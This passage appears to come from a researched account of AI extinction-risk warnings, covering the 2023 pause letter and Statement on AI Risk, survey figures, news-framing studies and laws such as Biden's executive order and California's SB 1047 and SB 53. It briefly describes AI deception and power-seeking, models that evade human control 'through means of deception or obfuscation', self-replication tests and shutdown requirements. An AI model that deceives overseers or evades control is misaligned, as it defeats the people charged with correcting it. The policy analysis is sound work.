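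Scholars of AI were more worried about the stories. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics from computing, the social sciences, literature and other fields in the summer of 2020. The interviewees described positive stories as over-optimistic or nearly magical, and negative ones as either "existentially spectacular", with a superintelligence taking over, or about threats to people's livelihoods and safety. They all thought this split was unhelpful, and they blamed the media, science fiction and big technology companies. They said there were too few stories about ordinary uses, such as care for the elderly, climate models, cleaning and gardening, and about who gains and who loses from the technology.

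Some experts also worried that superintelligence stories, though important, might distract the public from what AI could actually do. This is an early form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern away from harms AI causes now. The interviews can't test this claim because, as Chubb and colleagues say, they studied experts' beliefs about AI stories, not the stories themselves. Their interview questions had also already asked the experts to name the dominant stories.

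## The news after ChatGPT and the extinction statement, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free, on 30 November 2022, and followed it in March 2023 with a stronger model, GPT-4. Until then, most public warnings about AI had come from individuals such as Hawking and Musk. In the spring of 2023, hundreds of people began signing joint warnings.

### A letter and a sentence

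The Future of Life Institute, the charity that Tegmark co-founded, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Early signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and the total later passed 30,000. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check.

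The signatories were more specific about the remedy than about the danger. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and the computing power used to train it secret, so nobody outside the company could have told for certain whether a new model exceeded the proposed limit.

The letter presents the danger as four questions about whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda, to automate all the jobs, to build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and to risk losing control of civilisation. Chatbots could already produce some propaganda in 2023, but no system could make people lose control of civilisation, and the letter doesn't describe the steps that lead from one to the other. It also calls the systems "digital minds", which takes a side in the dispute over whether AI is a tool or something like a mind.

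Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, summarized the letter as a warning about "potentially catastrophic effects on society". In the letter, those words describe other technologies that society has paused, such as human cloning. The signatories clearly meant readers to see AI as one of these technologies, so the summary is fair, but they never explained what the catastrophe would be.

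Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cites. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. They objected that the real harms came from companies exploiting workers, taking people's data and gathering power, and that talk of powerful digital minds hid who was responsible.

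No leading laboratory announced a pause. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted that nobody had put the moratorium into effect by the time the next warning came out.

That warning, the 22-word Statement on AI Risk, appeared on 30 May. It read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, had collected more than 350 signatures. Bengio signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the request to stop training.

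The extinction statement states only the stakes. It does not identify a type of AI, a way it could kill everyone, a date, a probability or anything a government should do. Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Australia's public broadcaster that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The statement's comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war make it seem more detailed than it is. Most readers have some idea of how a virus spreads and what a warhead does, so they can fill in the mechanism for those risks and may not notice that they have none for AI.

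The sentence also makes a narrower claim than many reports of it did. It is about priority, and a government can reasonably prioritize a risk that is smaller or less certain than nuclear war. But the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) referred to a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size that the signatories had not made.

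### Why the sentence was so short

The idea of a single sentence came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, who thought it would attract broader agreement than another long letter. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Hendrycks gave *The New York Times* the same reason, saying that the signatories might disagree about specifics. The statement was also meant to make the subject respectable. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), described how hard it could be to voice concern about the most severe risks. In its announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center said it hoped to bring the risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming absurd.

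The plan worked, but it made signatures less informative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people make a desperate effort to prevent it, told Fast Company for *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* that he could sign because the sentence sounds true both to someone who shares his view and to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control. He called it "a tent large enough to include me". A signature was therefore good evidence that the signer thought the risk deserved attention, but very weak evidence of what the signer expected to happen.

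The Center gave more detail outside the sentence. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) quotes an email in which Hendrycks listed "numerous pathways" to disaster, including AI-designed bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. On its website, the Center described others, such as deception and power-seeking by AI systems, and "enfeeblement", in which people hand so many tasks to machines that they can no longer govern themselves. It compared enfeeblement to the film *WALL-E*. Enfeeblement is close to what Butler imagined in 1863, but it is not extinction, the only outcome the sentence mentions.

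The extinction statement was short enough for newspapers to print all 22 words, and Meyer noted that he had quoted it in full. The website's list of pathways was too long for that, so many people probably saw the conclusion without any of the reasons offered for it.

### Five per cent, 16.2 per cent and p(doom)

Neither the letter nor the sentence includes a probability. The best-known figure came from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 and published in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace was at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. The survey went to people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, replied.

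In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median (the middle answer) was 5 per cent and the mean (the average) was 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. Five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent would produce the same two figures. Neither figure alone describes what "AI researchers think".

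Other respondents saw different wordings. When the question attributed the catastrophe to people's inability to control advanced AI, 661 answers had a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4 per cent. The answers are inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by a failure of control can't be more probable than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Chance differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Another likely explanation is that mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. When Grace and colleagues limited the question to the next 100 years, 655 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent.

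Retellings left out most of this. In January 2024, *New Scientist* ran a headline about a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause humans to go extinct, "say scientists". The headline omitted that the question also covered disempowerment, which may account for much of the probability. It also presented the median of a very wide range of guesses as a joint finding. In the same survey, 68.3 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, which fits badly with the headline.

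Something similar had happened to an earlier edition of the survey. Two days after the pause letter came out, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in *The New York Times* that half of more than 700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that the 10 per cent median came from the question about failure of control, which only 162 people had answered, so half of the respondents was 81 people.

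By the end of 2023 such numbers were usually given as p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as a half-joke among AI researchers and borrows the notation of probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. In December Kevin Roose wrote a column about it for *The New York Times*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put the chance at 10 to 25 per cent, and Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, at about 15. An AI executive and a competition lawyer probably reached their similar numbers by different reasoning, but p(doom) makes their views look alike. It combines every step from an AI's capabilities to the failure to contain it in one figure, so nobody can tell from it which step two people disagree about.

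The five questions from the opening section show how little of that reasoning the best-known texts of 2023 contain.

| Question | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk | Main survey question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Any more powerful than GPT-4 | "AI" | "Future AI advances" |
| What abilities? | Competing with humans at general tasks | None given | None given |
| What steps to harm? | Four kinds of harm, without steps | None given | None given |
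| What evidence? | Footnotes to research papers, books and interviews | None, apart from the signatories' standing | Each respondent's own judgement |
| What probability? | None given | None given | Median 5 per cent, mean 16.2 per cent |

### Counting the change in the news

Ryazanov and colleagues measured how the news changed in this period. They used articles published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023, with ChatGPT's launch in the middle, on 18 heavily visited free sites. Eight of the sites were based in the United States, five in Britain and five in India. The 5,846 articles that mentioned AI contained 49,120 sentences about it.

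The abstract of their paper describes a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly averages in the body show a smaller one, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, or slightly more than six times as many. The discrepancy doesn't affect their other results, which mostly compare shares.

They used software to label each sentence with semantic frames, which are narrower than the frames Entman described. A semantic frame is a type of situation with set roles. The word "warning", for example, refers to a situation with a speaker and a topic. The team picked out 19 frames related to danger and found at least one of them in 37.7 per cent of articles before the launch and 44.8 per cent after it.

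The share of frame labels for warnings tripled, and the share for risky situations rose by 87 per cent. Any changes in the shares for catastrophe, killing and weapons could be due to chance. Journalists reported many more warnings, but they were no more likely than before to use the vocabulary of any particular disaster.

Two members of the team, one trained in computer science and the other in social science, then read 400 sentences that contained danger frames. Half came from before the launch and half from after it. They sorted the sentences independently, with these results:

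| Share of the 200 sentences in each period | Computer scientist, before and after | Social scientist, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a source of danger | 35% to 64% | 31% to 67.5% |
| Unspecified or very broad threat | 13% to 28% | 16% to 30.5% |
| Danger to humanity's existence | 11.5% to 16.5% | 10.5% to 17.5% |
| AI has a positive role | 28% to 17.5% | 29% to 14.5% |

The last three rows do not add up to the total because the coders also had categories for jobs, crime, specific incidents and neutral sentences. The two coders agreed on about four in five sentences when classifying them as negative, neutral or positive. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, were 0.675 before the launch and 0.637 after it. Both scores are around the bottom of the range in which researchers treat results as tentative. Ryazanov and colleagues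 report no such score for the finer categories, including unspecified threats.

Unspecified threats roughly doubled, but so did the total number of sentences in which AI was the danger. The unspecified share of those sentences rose from 37 to 44 per cent for the computer scientist and fell from 52 to 45 per cent for the social scientist. So the study clearly shows that readers saw a larger number of vague warnings, but not that the typical sentence about the dangers of AI became vaguer.

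Among sentences that presented AI as a threat, the share about existential danger fell from about a third before ChatGPT's launch to about a quarter after it, while worries about fraud, cheating and jobs grew. The proportion of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, stayed at about 1.9 per cent.

The data end one day after the Statement on AI Risk came out. They include the weeks after the pause letter but almost none of the coverage of the Statement, so the Statement can't have caused the rise in unspecified threats. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused it either. Because they analyzed single sentences, a threat that looks unspecified may be explained in the next sentence, and the articles could contain more detail than the table suggests.

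The share of sentences that gave AI a human role, as a thinker or speaker, fell from 3.22 to 2.33 per cent, which goes against the idea that the press increasingly treated AI as a person. Much of the fall came from one cliché of 2022, in which journalists showed what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 60. It accounted for more than a fifth of the earlier sentences that gave AI a human role. Phrases such as "AI said" became more common. Coverage also grew so much that the number of sentences with AI in a human role rose from 190 to 1,011, so general news readers probably saw more of them.

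Anthropomorphism was also harder to code than danger. The two coders agreed on 65 per cent of the earlier sentences and 59.5 per cent of the later ones. The computer scientist tended to treat words such as "learning" as ordinary technical terms, while the social scientist was more likely to see human qualities in the language.

The evidence on open references to fiction is even less certain. The computer scientist put 16 of the earlier danger sentences and one of the later ones in a category for fictional references and text that people had prompted chatbots to write, while the social scientist put none there from either period. Journalists in this sample rarely invoked a story like *The Terminator* in the sentence that described the danger, though readers may still have thought of one.

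Mike Perkins and Jasper Roe studied 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. They found warnings of coming danger, many attempts to explain or demystify the new tools, and no strong political divide. Few headlines have room to explain how a danger would come about, however, so they are a poor source for studying such explanations.

### Other countries and social media

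In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect of AI in them. This produced 47,731 effects from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. The model then sorted the effects into categories.

Existential risk ranked fifth of the six reported categories, appearing in 7.24 per cent of the articles that mentioned some harm. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 per cent of these articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 per cent. Existential risk appeared in slightly less than 3 per cent of all 42,853 articles collected.

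Existential risk appeared in 9.0 per cent of articles in both Europe and the Middle East, and 6.7 per cent in North America. It appeared least often in Africa. The share was 9.1 per cent in outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check classes as right-biased and 6.8 per cent in those it classes as left-biased. It was 23.1 per cent in right-biased outlets in Oceania, but the sample included very few of them.

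These rankings need some caution because GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about categories. Allaham and colleagues kept only the six of twelve categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases that people had marked, so "fifth of six" means fifth among the categories that the model could find reasonably well. Even in some of those six, it included many cases that people had put elsewhere. The difference between left and right is small enough for these errors to matter.

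*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the team's second study, compares six individual countries but has no separate category for existential risk. The closest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 21.4 per cent of Israeli articles and 20.0 per cent of American ones. In this category, left-biased American outlets wrote mainly about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-biased ones wrote mainly about mass harm, extinction or loss of control over civilisation. Because the category combines such different worries, its figures can't be used to rank countries by their concern about extinction.

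Social media has much more text and less room for explanation. Anthis and colleagues analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. Their software grouped words that people use in similar contexts into clusters. In the tweets, the five words nearest the centre of the cluster they labelled "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". All five describe outcomes or visions of the future, and none refers to a type of system or a method of killing. Another cluster in the tweets contained "movie", "RoboCop" and "Terminator".

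In the newspapers, a cluster labelled "X-risk Campaigns" contained both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". The CSET search terms had the same mixture in 2021. But five words are weak evidence of what people argued, and the researchers chose which clusters to publish and how to label them. The tweets they collected end on 20 April 2023, when Twitter was closing its research access, so they can't show how people there reacted to the Statement on AI Risk.

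Some of their interviews suggest that large words without detail can make people stop listening. A software engineer told them in 2023 that when someone says "catastrophic", "I switch off completely". One engineer doesn't represent the profession, but the remark illustrates how a warning can fail because it sounds too big.

In a 2024 comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues proposed four narratives about AI that researchers should study. One is about existential risk, another focuses on immediate harms to society, and a third treats both as serious. The fourth is effective accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible. The narratives differ in which future or harm they emphasise, and each could be told with a great deal of technical detail or none.

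None of these studies measured technical detail directly, by recording whether an article identified a system, an ability, a sequence of steps and the evidence for them. The "unspecified" category in Ryazanov and colleagues comes closest, but a sentence can fall outside it just by mentioning extinction, without explaining how extinction would happen. Allaham and colleagues could not have recovered the steps, because GPT-4o reduced each harm to a short summary before anyone classified it. The complaint that warnings in this period lacked technical detail is plainly true of the 22-word extinction statement, but for the news as a whole it is a plausible guess.

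### The *Nature* editorial and the low bar

On 27 June 2023, four weeks after the Statement, the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It said such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate while the people AI already harms go unheard. It compared the doomsday talk to a magician's sleight of hand and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks.

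Present harms can be described in more detail than the risk of extinction. Allaham and colleagues found American press coverage of the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a facial recognition system wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. The case has a known type of system, error, chain of events and victim. A police department could change its rules because of it, but the Statement on AI Risk contains no such details for an official to act on.

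The evidence for other parts of the editorial is weaker. The editors wrote that researchers they had spoken to were frustrated by doomsday talk dominating the debate. In the news samples, existential danger accounted for about a sixth of the sentences about danger after ChatGPT's launch, and for 7 per cent of the articles about harms over almost three years. Such talk may have dominated meetings between executives and ministers, but nobody counted it there. The editors also offered no measurement of whether it distracts people from other harms, which experimenters studied later.

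Critics were still arguing in 2026 that doom talk helps companies raise money. Whether it does depends partly on how audiences shorten the message. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may reduce "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. This is their interpretation, and they did not measure it. If they are right, a sincere warning could help the industry without anyone intending it to.

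The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, attacked the editorial on different grounds. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing one may kill the patient, while criminal courts accept that some guilty people go free because convicting the innocent is so bad. In each case, the harm an error would do determines who has to prove what. Price concluded that the burden of proof falls mostly on those who want to dismiss an existential risk, since wrongly dismissing it could mean losing everything.

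Suppose a precaution that costs C would prevent a disaster with a loss of L. Under the principle, the precaution is worth taking if the probability of the disaster is greater than C divided by L, so a larger loss justifies it at a lower probability. Price suggested the risk of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit for acceptable risk. Even at that probability, a disaster that would kill all eight billion people means an expected loss of 800 lives.

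His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials reacted with scorn, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price thought *Nature* had shown the same disdain for experts, without comparable expertise behind its own view.

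Price considered the objection that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe as engineers can for a rocket failure. He replied that the two cases differ only in degree, since the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on and managers often have to act on experts' rough judgements. He also considered the objection that worrying about AI is like giving in to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your money and threatens a harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to oblige you to pay. Price replied that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

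The second reply depends on estimates such as the survey's 5 per cent, which changed with the wording of the question. But it holds even if the researchers were a hundred times too pessimistic, because 5 per cent would then become one in 2,000, still far above one in 10 million. Price makes a stronger case than an editorial that called the concern fearmongering and gave no reason to think the probability negligible.

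His principle is less useful for deciding what to do. The probability needed to justify a response depends on C as well as L, and "taking the risk seriously" can mean anything from funding research to halting an industry. If a research programme costs a thousandth as much as a worldwide halt, the probability needed to justify it is a thousandth as large. Some responses to AI, such as giving a single government control of the technology, might also carry catastrophic risks, and the same low threshold applies to those. Price asked only that people concerned with short-term and long-term risks work together, which is a modest request. The six-month pause was a larger one, and his argument alone doesn't justify it.

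The *Challenger* warning was also more specific than the Statement on AI Risk, a difference that Price did not dwell on. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, could identify the part that would fail, the condition that would make it fail and the launch on which it might happen, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day. Thiokol's managers could assess his warning within hours, and at first they accepted it and recommended a delay. The signatories of the statement identified none of these things. The low bar is a good reason to investigate a warning like theirs, starting with which part would fail.

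## Warnings become legal definitions, 2023 to 2025

Lawmakers who took up these warnings needed more precise terms than the people who had signed them, because a company must be able to work out whether a rule applies to it, and a court must be able to decide whether the company broke the rule. The words "AI" and "extinction" alone are too vague for this. Between 2023 and 2025, officials in Washington, Sacramento, Albany and Brussels replaced them with counts of arithmetic operations, numbers of casualties and sums of money.

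### A speech and a summit

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole Statement on AI Risk aloud to the European Parliament. She introduced it as a warning from hundreds of developers, academics and experts, and added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated (von der Leyen, 2023). She didn't explain how AI could cause extinction. She then asked for quick adoption of the EU's AI Act, proposed a global scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change, and offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers. The quotation mostly lent urgency to plans she already had. Giving start-ups access to supercomputers is an odd response to a risk of extinction, and the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the Statement was published.

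Local politicians also wanted rules for AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. But 52 per cent of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Most expected familiar harms, with 83 per cent expecting more surveillance and 69 per cent more misinformation.

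Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken German codes. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. They wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" rather than machines that rebel.

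The declaration partly answers the first two of the five questions. It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the boundary moves whenever a company releases a better model. The abilities of concern are in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments didn't describe how the models would cause harm or estimate the probability, and they acknowledged that nobody fully understood what these models could do. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that some observers wanted more specificity, but Washington and Beijing probably wouldn't both have signed a much more specific text. The governments also agreed to support a scientific review, which became the International AI Safety Report.

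### The Entity and the executive order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. That day, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order* that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* during a weekend at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with Biden, told them that if the president had not been concerned already, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

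Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which goes further than Reed did. In San Francisco in June, a month before the film opened, Biden had already questioned civil society groups about AI. Reed also described other things that had alarmed the president, including fake pictures of him and his dog and software that can imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien link the fakes to a specific policy, the labelling of AI-generated content, but don't link the film to any policy.

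One clause of the order does describe something like the Entity. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that is good, or could easily become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its three examples are making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example resembles the rogue machines of fiction but leaves out their motives, so officials can test whether a model deceives its overseers without deciding whether it wants anything.

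The order therefore answers the questions about the system and its abilities, but it doesn't describe how a model that evades control would hurt anyone or put a number on "serious risk". It required companies to provide the evidence by reporting their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. The tests were to cover biological weapons, software attacks and self-replication.

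### What 10^26 operations means

A company can't test a model before training it, so the order also used a measure that companies could calculate in advance. Until the Commerce Department set a better measure, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second.

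At its full theoretical speed, the smallest reportable cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for general models. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and at 40 per cent of it the same cluster would take 29 days. The order set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower, so the cluster would reach it in under 17 minutes at full speed.

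The number of operations also gives a rough estimate of cost. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 10^26 operations at 40 per cent efficiency take about 69 million hours of chip time. That costs $139 million at $2 an hour, or $97 million at $1.40. The difference mattered in California, where legislators added a dollar amount to the threshold.

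The number of operations is only an indirect measure of danger, though it is hard to argue about. Developers learn to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are weaker relative to the best. It may also miss a small model with one dangerous skill.

A new order revoked Biden's, and with it the federal threshold, on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, instead uses a classified benchmark of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether the order covers it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This measures danger more directly than counting operations does, but outsiders can't check the result.

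### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group that published the extinction statement.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. On the figures above, the same model would be covered if it were trained when chips rented for $2 an hour, but not if they rented for $1.40. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

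Legislators then had to define the harm. They listed three kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

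A fourth category covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information a model provided if an ordinary person could reasonably find it elsewhere, such as in a library book.

The third kind brought the story of the runaway machine into the bill. Suppose a company lets an AI agent run unsupervised for weeks, and the agent breaks into bank accounts and moves $600 million. A human who did this would need criminal intent to be guilty. Under the bill, nobody would have to prove that the agent intended anything, because the test is whether the same conduct by a person would be a crime. Wiener and his colleagues thereby avoided the old dispute between Samuel and Norbert Wiener over whether a machine can have a will. Over the summer, the test changed from a "serious or violent felony" in June to a broader class of crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross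 negligence by August.

The bill specified exactly which systems it covered and described the last step to harm, but not the steps before it. It contained no evidence that such harms were likely, and left developers to produce that evidence by testing their models and recording the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It used the phrase "unreasonable risk" instead of a probability. American courts have long interpreted such phrases. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand defined negligence using the same comparison of cost, probability and loss that Price made for AI.

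### Checking the claims about the bill

Both sides made claims that anyone could compare with the text, though the text kept changing while they argued.

The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Wiener called this "categorically false", and he was right. The full bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, damages and court orders, but it does not make failing to anticipate misuse a crime. An earlier draft required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying under oath. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*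 (2024) lists the perjury provision among those that opponents had distorted.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in an essay for Fortune (2024) that the bill would penalise developers, stifle open-source software and hamper academic research. She objected partly to the "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which they can't do once others have downloaded copies. In his reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the requirement didn't cover copies outside the developer's control. The final text supports his reading. The June draft was less clear, because it listed "a covered model" among the things to shut down without adding that the developer had to control it.

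Li's concern about open-source models had a better basis elsewhere in the bill. Developers had to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models did not pose an unreasonable risk, including copies they did not control. A company that published a model for download could therefore be responsible for what a stranger did with it after removing its safeguards. The harm is the same whoever removes the safeguards, so whether this is a flaw depends on whether developers should bear that risk.

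Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, wrote to legislators that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). He had a point, and the problem remained in the final text, which required developers to hire outside auditors from January 2026 but let officials issue the regulations those auditors had to follow as late as January 2027.

Supporters also overstated their case. In a June analysis, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the requirements affected only models costing over $100 million, and that only new legislation could change this amount. The first claim leaves out fine-tuned models. At $2 an hour, fine-tuning a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million, so a company could fall under the bill for well under half of $100 million, though this is still far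 more than most start-ups could afford. The second claim is right apart from a later inflation adjustment, although a state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027.

The committee also called the duties "basic risk assessments" and the bare minimum, and Marcus noted that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily. The duties were manageable for a company that could train a model over the $100 million line, but they were more than basic. The bill required a safety protocol with nine specified parts, annual audits, a yearly statement signed by a senior officer and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. Breaking a promise to the White House carried no set penalty, but under the bill a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat could owe up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For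 a model over the $100 million line, those maximum penalties come to at least $10 million and $30 million.

Experts and companies took mixed positions on the bill. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) disagreed with Li but praised her scientific work. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic secured amendments and then told the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement.

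### The veto

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that there was a problem to solve and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI abilities were heading.

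The first of these objections is a reason to cover more models, and the second is a reason to cover fewer uses. The second also describes only part of the bill. The ban on release applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it would not have stopped people from using a large model to write recipes. But the model's developer would still have needed the protocol, the shutdown capability and the audits. Newsom did not propose another way to identify dangerous models before anyone had built and tested them.

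### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, with Li among its leaders. Its report led to a second bill from Wiener, SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The Senate passed its version 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the final bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 still uses the threshold Newsom had criticised. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total that now includes any later fine-tuning, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators acknowledged his objection in their findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation might then be necessary.

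The larger change was in what developers have to do. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

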